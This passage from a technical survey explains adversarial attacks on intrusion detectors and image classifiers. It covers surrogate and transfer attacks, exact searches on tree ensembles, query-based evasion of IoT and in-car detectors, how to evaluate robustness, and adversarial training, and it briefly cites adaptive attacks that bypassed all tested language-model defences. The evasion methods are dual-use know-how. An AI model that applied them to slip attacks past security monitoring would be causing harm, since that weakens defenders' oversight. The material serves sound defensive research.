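One way around a flat score is to estimate its slope from larger steps. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, average the following quantity over many random directions $u$:

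$$\frac{g(x+\sigma u) - g(x)}{\sigma}\,u,$$

where $g$ is the quantity the attacker wants to lower and $\sigma$ is the step size. For the flood at 0.55, a downward step of 0.01 changes nothing, so the estimate is zero. A downward step of 0.1 crosses the threshold and gives $(-1-1)/0.1 \times (-1) = 20$, which tells the attacker to lower the rate.

### Searching the trees exactly

An attacker who can read the trees can find the best attack directly instead of relying on estimates. The trees' thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the score is constant within each one. The best attack moves the input to the nearest box with the other label. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, formulated this search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

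Each comparison in the ensemble becomes a variable that equals 1 if the comparison is true, and each leaf gets a variable that equals 1 if the input ends there. Constraints keep these variables consistent. For example, if one tree tests whether the packet rate is below 0.3 and another tests whether it is below 0.5, the first variable cannot be 1 while the second is 0. Exactly one leaf per tree can be active, and it must agree with the comparisons above it. A final constraint requires the active leaves' values to add up to a score that gives the wrong label. The solver then finds the solution closest to the original input, by any of the usual distances.

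This guarantees the smallest possible change, but it can be slow. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding any input with a chosen label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle with $m$ conditions into an ensemble with one tree per condition. Each tree outputs +1 if its condition holds and $-m$ otherwise, so the total is positive only if all the conditions hold. An attack that was fast on every ensemble would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

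Ordinary ensembles were much easier to attack than this worst case, and the solver ran in acceptable time. On handwritten digits, Kantchelian and colleagues found that smaller changes could fool boosted trees and random forests than any other model they tested, including linear models and a three-layer neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues' account, which attributes adversarial examples to linearity in models, does not easily explain this result because tree ensembles are extremely non-linear.

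### Training a surrogate

An attacker without access to the target can train a surrogate model and use its gradients instead. The procedure has four steps:

1. Obtain data that resemble the target's. The attacker can query the target and use its answers as labels, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files, or collect data that are already labelled.
2. Compute features from the data, as close as possible to those the target uses, and train a differentiable model on them.
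3. Attack this model with FGSM, PGD or another white-box method.
4. Give the altered inputs to the target.

The second step needs little guesswork for images because the pixels are the features, but for traffic the attacker has to guess which features the detector computes. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters on five detectors. With 10% of the target's features, roughly a third to two-thirds of attacks succeeded, depending on the detector. With 40%, success ranged from 57% to almost 100%.

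The amount of training data mattered less in these tests. Attacks built on a surrogate trained on a random 1% of the target's training data still succeeded 90–96% of the time. But this surrogate was the same type of model as the target, and its data came from the same recordings. An outsider who collects traffic on another network would have neither advantage.

### Why one model's adversarial examples fool another

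Let $g$ be the target's gradient at some input and $h$ the surrogate's. If the attacker moves a distance ε in the direction of $h$, the target's loss rises by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack on the target would move along $g$ itself and raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. If it is 0.3, the attacker needs a budget about three times as large for the same effect.

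Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. Their cosine is typically about 0.09 for a record with 115 columns and about 0.003 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values. Regular transfer of attacks between models therefore suggests that the models have learned something in common. *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks* (Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work on images and Android malware that also found gradient alignment, the complexity of the target and the variance of the loss to be important.

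Zhang and colleagues attribute the shared part to non-robust features, like the faint textures in photographs described earlier. In botnet traffic, these included the duration of a flow and the total time between its packets. Attacks became less successful as Zhang and colleagues removed such features, but this nearly follows from the definition, since they had selected the features partly by how well attacks on them worked. A more informative result is that models trained only on non-robust features were still highly accurate, so ordinary training does little to stop a detector from relying on them.

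Similar patterns appear in other domains. According to Nowroozi and colleagues, attacks in experiments on three image datasets transferred better between similar architectures and between accurate models, while large models made worse surrogates. For text, Wallace and colleagues trained a model to imitate a production machine translation system, then fooled the production system with attacks developed on the imitation. Their trigger "championship" also transferred between text classifiers.

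An attack can move every input in the right direction and still fail to transfer if the perturbation is too small. Suppose the surrogate is the earlier three-input classifier, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a score of 0.1. The target has weights (1.6, −1.3, 0.7) and gives the same input a score of 0.12. The corresponding weights have the same signs, so an FGSM step computed on the surrogate lowers both scores. With ε = 0.03, the surrogate's score falls to −0.005 and its label flips, but the target's score falls only to 0.012. With ε = 0.05, both labels flip.

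Attacks that look for the smallest change, such as DeepFool, stop as soon as the surrogate makes a mistake. Nowroozi, Ghelichkhani and colleagues (2023) make this point about standard attack software in *Unscrambling the Rectification of Adversarial Attacks Transferability across Computer Networks*. They instead continue past the surrogate's boundary by a chosen margin, within a limit on the total change, and report better transfer for FGSM, JSMA and several other attacks. However, their printed algorithm also checks the target's answer during the search, which an outsider may be unable to do.

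### Transfer between networks trained on traffic

In 2021, Nowroozi and colleagues tested transfer between two convolutional networks, one with 9 convolutional layers and one with 15, on three datasets. The first, N-BaIoT, contains traffic from nine commercial IoT devices, some of it recorded while they were infected with the Mirai and BASHLITE botnets. The second contains legitimate domain names and names generated by malware. The third, RIPE Atlas, comes from a system of sensors that measure the internet. The networks received all three as 64 × 64 arrays, like small images.

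Each network served as the surrogate for the other. Nowroozi and colleagues ran five attacks and measured success on 250 altered examples, counting an attack as transferable if it fooled the target more than half the time. The table gives the results when both networks were trained on the same data. For JSMA, θ is how much the attack changes a value.

| Data | Attack | 9-layer surrogate, 15-layer target | 15-layer surrogate, 9-layer target |
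|---|---|---|---|
| N-BaIoT | JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| N-BaIoT | JSMA, θ = 0.01 | Failed on surrogate | 99.6% |
| N-BaIoT | Basic iterative method, three strengths | 0–0.3% | 0–2% |
| N-BaIoT | PGD | 1.0% | 0% |
| Domain names | JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 50.2% | 0% |
| Domain names | Basic iterative method, ε = 0.1 | 1% | 41% |
| Domain names | Basic iterative method, ε = 0.01 or 0.001 | 0% | 100% |
| Domain names | L-BFGS | 4% | 63% |
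| Domain names | PGD | 0% | 32% |

Nowroozi and colleagues count five transferable cases, although the 50.2% result also passes their threshold. On RIPE Atlas, no attack succeeded more than 1.4% of the time. The RIPE Atlas results may be unreliable, because the published sizes of the changes are identical to figures given for the other datasets.

The results are nearly all-or-nothing. On domain names, the basic iterative method always transferred in one direction at two strengths but almost never in the other. The changes to the inputs were also large. On N-BaIoT, this method changed at least one value by 50 to 65 levels, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255. Inputs altered this much may no longer have resembled the training data, and the target may have given nearly all of them the same label. The attack's success would then depend on which label that was, not on how well the gradients aligned.

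Changing the target's design weakened transfer. When Nowroozi and colleagues replaced the convolutional target with an LSTM, the success rate of one JSMA attack fell from 99.6% to 23.6%, and that of L-BFGS fell from 63% to 0.1%. They propose this switch as a defence, but an attacker who suspected it could train an LSTM surrogate.

Attacks transferred at most 20% of the time when the two neural networks had the same design but different data, and at most 4% when both design and data differed. These failures are easy to misread because the networks had different tasks. One separated botnet traffic from normal traffic, and the other separated malicious domain names from legitimate ones. They could accept each other's inputs only because both used 64 × 64 arrays, but a botnet record is neither a malicious nor a legitimate domain name. A more realistic test would train two botnet detectors on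 traffic from different computer networks.

The same distinction applies to attacks that move between domains. An adversarial photograph cannot become an adversarial flow record, because its pixels do not correspond to packet counts or durations. When researchers apply an image attack to traffic, they reuse the procedure for calculating a change to the input but must run it again on a model trained on traffic.

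### Neural surrogates against trees

Attacks may not transfer between neural networks and trees because the two divide the input space so differently. When Zhang and colleagues used a simple neural network as the surrogate, about half of the attacks on other neural networks succeeded on average. Against XGBoost, a popular type of boosted trees, only 0.64% succeeded on one dataset and 3.40% on another.

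They had more success with a surrogate that combined neural networks and trees. They estimated its gradient from larger steps, as described above, and gave more weight to the models that were harder to fool. On traffic from a video network infected with Mirai, this attack succeeded 59.4% of the time against XGBoost and 62.8% against a random forest. JSMA on a neural surrogate succeeded 7.35% and 0% of the time, respectively. The combined surrogate contained tree models like the targets, and in this comparison the attacker knew exactly which features the target used.

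In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, however, Hossain and Moriano found that attacks computed on a surrogate neural network were enough to defeat tree-based detectors. The controller area network (CAN) connects the computers inside a car. Each message carries up to eight bytes of data, and the detectors had to identify malicious messages from those bytes alone. They trained a neural network and four tree-based models on part of a dataset of about 1.55 million messages, of which 3.2% were malicious. They then attacked the neural network, changing each byte by at most 1 or at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255, and gave the altered messages to the tree-based models.

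The table gives the percentage of malicious messages that each model missed in one scenario, in which false messages switch on the reversing light.

| Model | Before attack | FGSM, ε = 5 | PGD, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (surrogate) | 11.0 | 11.0 | 20.7 | 45.5 |
| Decision tree | 1.8 | 1.8 | 58.8 | 95.0 |
| Random forest | 1.7 | 1.7 | 39.3 | 92.7 |
| Extra trees | 1.8 | 1.8 | 14.6 | 50.3 |
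| XGBoost | 2.1 | 2.1 | 53.5 | 93.4 |

PGD fooled most of the trees more often than it fooled the network it was designed for. FGSM had almost no effect even on that network, and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, did no better than FGSM. This suggests that the network's gradient was too flat to follow and that much of PGD's effect came from its random start.

If so, the trees were vulnerable to noise, and the experiment provides little evidence about transfer. Injected messages may repeat the same few byte values, and a tree can learn thresholds very close to those values, so a change of one or two levels would push a message past them. Extra trees choose their thresholds more randomly, which might explain why they did better here. To separate noise from transfer, a researcher could add random changes of the same size and compare the results.

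The study's other figures make this harder to settle. In a test on mixed traffic, FGSM with ε = 5 reduced the decision tree's correlation score from 0.93 to 0.10, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. That drop is incompatible with the error rates from the separate tests on benign and malicious messages. Either the attack worked differently in the mixed test, or some of the figures are wrong.

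Hossain and Moriano conclude that extra trees offer the best balance of robustness, with miss rates generally below 60%. But in the scenario where false messages switch the reversing light off, extra trees had a miss rate of 99.7% under PGD with ε = 5. The claim that the neural network failed completely in another scenario is based on only six altered messages. The network had already missed all 88 malicious messages of that type before any attack. They also do not claim that the altered messages would still have their intended effect on the car.

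### Asking the target for its answers

An attacker who can see the target's predictions needs neither gradients nor a surrogate. Vitorino and colleagues tested this on four tree-based models: a random forest, two boosted-tree models (XGBoost and LightGBM), and an isolation forest, which flags unusual records without labels. Their method learns the value ranges and combinations typical of each type of attack, then alters malicious flows within those patterns to keep them valid and coherent. It uses only the model's predicted class and makes up to 30 attempts.

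The accuracy figures cover malicious flows only. On IoT-23, a set of recordings from real IoT devices, all four models separated malicious from benign flows with over 99% accuracy before the attack. Afterwards, XGBoost had the lowest accuracy, at 68.35%. On BoT-IoT, accuracy fell to 26.04% for LightGBM and 34.31% for the isolation forest, although the latter's accuracy was below 85% even without an attack.

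When the models also classified the type of attack, making malicious flows pass as benign was harder than causing any error. On BoT-IoT, an untargeted attack reduced the accuracy of the random forest and XGBoost to about 65%, while a separate attack targeting only the benign class reduced it to 87.50% and 97.14%, respectively. On IoT-23, LightGBM's accuracy fell to 32.11% under the untargeted attack and 57.78% under the targeted one. Because the method makes only 30 attempts and doesn't use the trees' structure, a stronger search might find more evasions.

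Vitorino and colleagues also trained each model with one altered copy of every malicious flow. On BoT-IoT, the three models other than the isolation forest then kept more than 97% accuracy under attack when separating malicious from benign flows. The same method altered the flows for both training and testing, so this is evidence of resistance to that method rather than to attacks in general. The accuracy measure also does not count false alarms, so a model that called every flow malicious would score 100%.

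## Checking that an attack was strong enough

A successful attack proves that a model makes an error, provided that the altered input stays within the limits and still belongs to its original class. A failed attack proves much less, because the search may have missed an error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this an asymmetry, because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can.

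Let $A_{\text{worst}}$ be the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly whatever allowed change an attacker makes. Any particular attack tries only some of those changes, so the robust accuracy it measures satisfies

$$A_{\text{worst}} \le A_{\text{attack}}.$$

A robust accuracy of 60% therefore means that accuracy in the worst case is at most 60%, and it could be zero.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that trying every allowed change would find the worst case but is usually intractable. With a budget of 8 grey levels either way, each pixel can take up to 17 values, so a 784-pixel digit has up to $17^{784}$ versions, a number with 965 digits. Random sampling is a poor substitute because it can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of revealing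 a failure.

Running several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, but only if the tester combines them input by input. Suppose two attacks each fool a different 50 of the same 100 images. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but no image withstands both, so the combined robust accuracy is 0%.

### A defence that rounds its input

The three-input classifier from the section on image attacks has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and gives the input (0.3, 0.6, 0.4) a score of 0.1. Suppose its developer adds a defence that rounds each of the three values to the nearest tenth before classifying them. Raising the first value from 0.3 to 0.31 then has no effect, because it rounds back to 0.3. The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so the gradient of the whole model is zero. The model looks perfectly robust because FGSM returns the input unchanged, however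 large ε is.

To get around this, the attacker runs the model with rounding as usual but treats rounding as the identity function when computing the gradient. If $q$ is the rounding step and $f$ the classifier, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x f(q(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=q(x)}.$$

This recovers the original weights. With ε = 0.06, FGSM produces (0.24, 0.66, 0.34), which rounds to (0.2, 0.7, 0.3) and scores −0.25, so the label flips. Without the rounding defence, the score would have been −0.11. Rounding made this attack more damaging because it turned each change of 0.06 into a change of 0.1.

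Rounding protects this input at ε = 0.04, a budget that would fool the undefended classifier. But an input of (0.26, 0.64, 0.36) rounds to the same three values, and a budget of 0.02 is enough to flip its label. The protection depends on how close an input is to a rounding threshold.

Athalye and colleagues call the general technique backward pass differentiable approximation. When computing the gradient, it replaces any step that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Using the replacement in the forward pass as well was far less effective in their tests. They used the identity function as the replacement against two real defences, one that reduced the number of colour levels in a photograph and one that applied JPEG compression. Both came from a group of five image transformations, the best of which had kept accuracy above 60% in its developers' tests. Athalye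 and colleagues' attacks reduced accuracy to 0% with the same budget.

The rounding defence is a case of gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues explain that masking can make a gradient search fail without shrinking the set of inputs that fool the model. Randomness can have the same effect. The original tests of one defence, which randomly switches off parts of a network, used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step, corrected a numerical fault, and reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Very long computations can also mask gradients by making them vanish or explode. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans an image pixel by pixel before classifying it, fell from a claimed accuracy of 46% to 9% once Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient of the cleaning step.

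### Defences that failed under adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues applied such attacks to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, whose designers had claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were as robust as claimed, and both involved training the network on adversarial examples.

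One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of on–off indicators. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed accuracy of 80% at ε = 0.031. The adaptive attack lowered this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the network against an attack that masking had weakened, so the network never learned to withstand a stronger one.

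Developers then began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they examined, although the developers had tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks.

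Many developers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had optimised a loss that was a poor guide to success, so even a perfect search could have failed to make the model err. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only known techniques. No single attack would have broken all 13 defences, so they concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past all 12 language-model defences they tested, with success rates above 90% against most.

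### The four attacks in AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a tool that automates the part of testing that does not depend on the defence. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

The first is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. In a run of 100 steps, the first check comes after 22. If fewer than 17 of those steps raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the previous check and the step size did not change then. Later checks come closer together, so the search moves from exploring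 widely to refining one area. (CAPGD uses much the same rule on flow records.)

This first attack maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and can fail on an overconfident network. Suppose the correct class has a raw score (logit) of 10 and two other classes have 7 and 2. The correct class has a probability of about 0.95, and the loss has a usable gradient. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, the network makes the same decisions, but the probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient to zero.

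The second attack therefore runs APGD on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. In its basic form this is

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the correct class's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals −(10 − 7)/(10 − 2) = −0.375, before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.

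The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries, so it can find errors that the other attacks miss because of gradient masking. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that three networks still classified correctly under attack.

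| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, second loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Modified training loss | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

The three gradient attacks gave similar results on the adversarially trained network. The network with a modified training loss seemed highly robust under the first attack but had no robustness. The k-winners-take-all network is designed to disrupt gradients by keeping only the largest outputs of each layer. Square Attack found the most errors in it, while FAB found none.

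Croce and Hein also used AutoAttack to test 49 networks from published defences. All but one had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than the original papers reported, and 13 were more than 10 percentage points lower. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### What AutoAttack misses

AutoAttack remains the standard tool for image classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that gradient masking is unlikely to have inflated its own results, because AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients. This is only partial reassurance, because a defence can mask its gradients and also defeat the gradient-free attack.

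*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that adding a small trainable front end to a classifier masked its gradients so well that PGD and the gradient attacks in AutoAttack mostly failed. Square Attack could still break a single network of this kind, but not a group of them from which the defence picked at random. On CIFAR-10, such a group kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the study puts the accuracy of these groups under adaptive attacks at virtually zero. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints an easily missed warning and suggests a version for randomised defences, but that version contains only gradient attacks, which masking can defeat.

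A published defence that combines a network's internal layers at several noisy resolutions failed in a similar way. It had withstood several leading attacks, but Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. Using standard adaptive techniques, they cut the defence's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. An earlier version of their report had a bug that made the changes to the images ten times larger than the defence allowed. The corrected attack still worked, but the mistake shows why a tester should measure every altered input before counting it as a success.

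Even without masking, a stronger attack may exist. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites LAFEAT, which uses a network's inner layers, as evidence that a single attack can do better without combining several methods. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, therefore lists the best known accuracy alongside AutoAttack's figure.

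### Signs of a weak search

Several simple comparisons can reveal that a search is failing. Most of them come from Athalye and colleagues.

1. Many small steps should do at least as much damage as one large step. If they do less, the search has probably become stuck or its settings stop it short, as seems to have happened when FGSM outperformed PGD in Ibitoye and colleagues' tests.
2. An unlimited budget should bring accuracy to zero if no other rule restricts the attack. For images, *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reasons that the attacker could turn every pixel the same grey. The attacker could also replace the image with a picture of something else. In that study, PGD with an unlimited budget did not reduce one defence's accuracy to zero, so the search was at fault.
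3. Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Adversarial examples copied from another network reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while its developers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.
4. Accuracy should settle as the number of steps and random restarts grows. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) doubled the steps of AutoAttack's APGD to 200 and used ten restarts instead of one. Accuracy barely changed for most defences, but for one called SODEF it fell by about nine percentage points. A black-box attack also beat AutoAttack on SODEF.

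Athalye and colleagues add that a larger attack budget should cause more errors, and that trying 100,000 random changes should not reveal an error that a gradient search missed.

Passing these tests does not prove that a search is strong. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often levels off after a few iterations at a loss well below the best one. The measured accuracy then stops changing while it is still too high, so a tester should also vary the step size and the loss function. A failed black-box attack is also weak evidence of robustness. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a face recognition network kept 88.8% accuracy under the black-box Square Attack but only 0.9% under the white-box APGD.

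### The same checks for traffic and text

Rounding can erase an attack's small steps on traffic records, as it does in the rounding defence. If an attack rounds the packet count to a whole number after every step, any step smaller than half a packet has no effect, however many times it is repeated. The attacker can avoid this by adding the steps to an unrounded copy of the record and rounding only when testing it against the model. A tester should also measure how far the finished record moved in each column, because correcting a record that breaks a rule can undo part of the change.

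A test with an unlimited budget needs two runs, one without domain constraints and one with them. Without constraints, the attack could turn any malicious record into a copy of a benign one, so the detector should catch none. With constraints, the detector may catch some even if the search is strong. For example, if a flood needs at least 10,000 packets a second to do harm, a detector that flags everything at or above that rate will catch every harmful flood. Accuracy above zero is therefore evidence of a weak search only in the run without constraints.

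Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is especially useful for network traffic, where many detectors are tree ensembles without gradients. Simonetto and colleagues' botnet results failed this check, since their evolutionary search found valid evasions where gradient attacks found none. One of their detectors withstood a short search but failed completely under a longer one, so a tester should wait for results to settle. AutoAttack cannot replace these tests because it ignores rules between columns, and its targeted loss uses the third- and fourth-highest class scores, which a two-class detector does not have.

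In text attacks, each step replaces a word or token, so the first comparison is between one replacement and many. If the attacker may replace every word and need not preserve the meaning, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker could substitute a text from another class. If the altered text must stay similar to the original, accuracy can legitimately remain above zero.

A fair comparison with a black-box attack must let both attacks use the same replacements. Blank-filling beat HotFlip on Tamber and colleagues' reward model, but the two methods proposed different words, so the result does not show that the gradient was misleading. Another check is to compare an attack that can choose any point in a region of embedding space with one limited to real words. If the region contains the embeddings of every permitted replacement, the first attack should succeed at least as often as the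 second.

The results of Morris and colleagues' synonym tests are closer to settled, because a much longer search raised the success rate only slightly. Both searches could still have missed the same errors.

### Does surviving PGD usually generalise?

Raj and colleagues, who compared three intrusion detectors in 2026, write that a defence that withstands PGD "usually generalizes" to other attacks with an ℓ∞ budget. Croce and Hein's results allow a rough test of this claim for images. APGD with the usual loss came within 5 percentage points of the full AutoAttack result for 16 of 25 networks they tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It overestimated robustness by more than 10 points for seven others, and by 89 points for one of those seven.

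"Usually" is therefore fair for that group, but it is not a safe assumption for a new defence, because nobody knows in advance which group the defence belongs to. Ordinary PGD can also overestimate accuracy under attack by several percentage points on a network that has real robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method had an accuracy of 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD, but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

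Raj and colleagues' PGD passes some of the checks, including the comparison with FGSM, and its 40 steps of ε/4 can cross the allowed region several times. But they started it only from the original record, used only one loss function, and did not try a black-box attack on the neural networks. The accuracies they report are upper bounds, so a better search could narrow the gap between the two networks at ε = 0.01, or reverse the ranking they partly base their recommendation on.

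Their claim also covers only changes of at most ε in each column. An intruder may prefer to change a few columns by a large amount, and surviving PGD within a small ℓ∞ budget is little evidence that a model would withstand such an attack.

### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no allowed change to an input can alter the model's answer. The share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy:

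$$A_{\text{certified}} \le A_{\text{worst}} \le A_{\text{attack}}.$$

FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier, so the earlier calculation also proves that no change with ε below about 0.029 can flip the three-input classifier's label for the example input.

For a neural network, one method is interval bound propagation. It replaces each input $x_i$ with the range from $x_i-\varepsilon$ to $x_i+\varepsilon$ and calculates the range of every later value, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no change within the budget can cause an error.

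The ranges are often too wide because the calculation ignores how values depend on one another. Suppose a network computes a score by making two copies of an input, subtracting one from the other and adding 0.1. The score is always 0.1. But if the input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3, so it cannot prove that the score is never negative. Failure to certify an input therefore does not prove that a successful attack exists, just as a failed attack does not prove that none exists.

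Randomised smoothing certifies a different model, one that classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least $p > 0.5$, no change with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. In practice the tester estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence instead of certainty.

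When a network's accuracy under attack is close to its certified accuracy, there is little doubt about its worst-case accuracy. Croce and Hein's 2020 tests included a handwritten-digit network trained in a way designed to make proofs possible. At ε = 0.3, its developers' attack had left it with 96.38% accuracy and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, while a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. The worst-case accuracy was therefore known to within 0.64 percentage points, or 64 of the 10,000 test digits. Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training for larger changes to CIFAR-10 photographs.

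For traffic, a proof that covers every change of up to ε in each column also covers every valid record in that region, since domain constraints only rule out some of those changes. For tree ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues' solver finds the exact smallest change that fools the model, which proves that no smaller change can.

Robustness is harder to certify for text. A 71-word review with four permitted substitutes for each word has about $4 \times 10^{49}$ versions, too many to check one by one, and bounds computed over a region of embeddings wide enough to contain all the substitutes tend to be very loose. Tekeste and colleagues still listed certified robustness for language processing as a critical research gap in 2026.

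## Training on attacks, and benchmarks of the resulting models

The two defences that withstood the attacks by Athalye and colleagues in 2018 both involved training the network on adversarial examples. Researchers have since applied adversarial training to tabular data and text, and built benchmarks that attack the trained models under fixed rules. Adversarial training works well on some data and badly on other data, and a useless model can score highly on a benchmark.

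### The training problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in Mądry and colleagues' formulation, looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so developers usually run PGD and accept whatever it finds. One training step goes as follows:

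1. Draw a batch of labelled examples.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and attack each example with PGD.
3. Compute the loss on the altered examples, using their original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters, and adjust the parameters to lower it.
5. Discard the altered examples and draw a new batch.

The attack has to run again at every training step because the parameters have changed and the old adversarial examples may no longer be the ones that produce the highest loss.

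The three-input classifier, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and constant −0.1, is small enough to train by hand. With ε = 0.05, FGSM changed the class A input (0.3, 0.6, 0.4) to (0.25, 0.65, 0.35) and lowered its score from 0.1 to −0.075. If the classifier converts a score $s$ to a probability of class A with $1/(1+e^{-s})$, the altered input has a probability of 0.48 and a loss of 0.73. One training step on this input, labelled as class A, with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to about (2.013, −0.966, 0.518) and the constant to −0.048. The original input now scores 0.183. The strongest attack with the same ε lowers this only to 0.008, so the label no longer changes.

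More than half of that improvement came from the constant, which raises the score of every input, including those in class B. If the developer trained only on class A, the classifier would eventually label every input "A", and no attack could change the label. Examples from class B normally prevent this, but some of the tabular models discussed below came close to it.

### What the training costs

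Ten-step PGD training needs ten gradient computations for the attack and one more to update the parameters, so each batch takes about 11 times as much computation as in ordinary training. FreeAT, one attempt to reduce this computation, uses each gradient computation for both the attack and the parameter update. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.95% for ten-step PGD training and 40.23% for FreeAT. At 16/255, accuracy was 22.29% for PGD training and 0% for FreeAT.

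Training with a single FGSM step takes even less computation, but it can fail suddenly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network trained this way at ε = 12/255 classified 80.23% of clean images correctly but 0.00% under AutoAttack. It resisted the single step used in training, but other perturbations within the same limit still fooled it. Starting the step from a random point led to the same failure, while N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise, kept 30.17% accuracy. Single-step training can work well at moderate ε. In the first of these two studies, N-FGSM scored 22.68% on the harder CIFAR-100 images at ε = 8/255, against 23.78% for ten-step PGD training.

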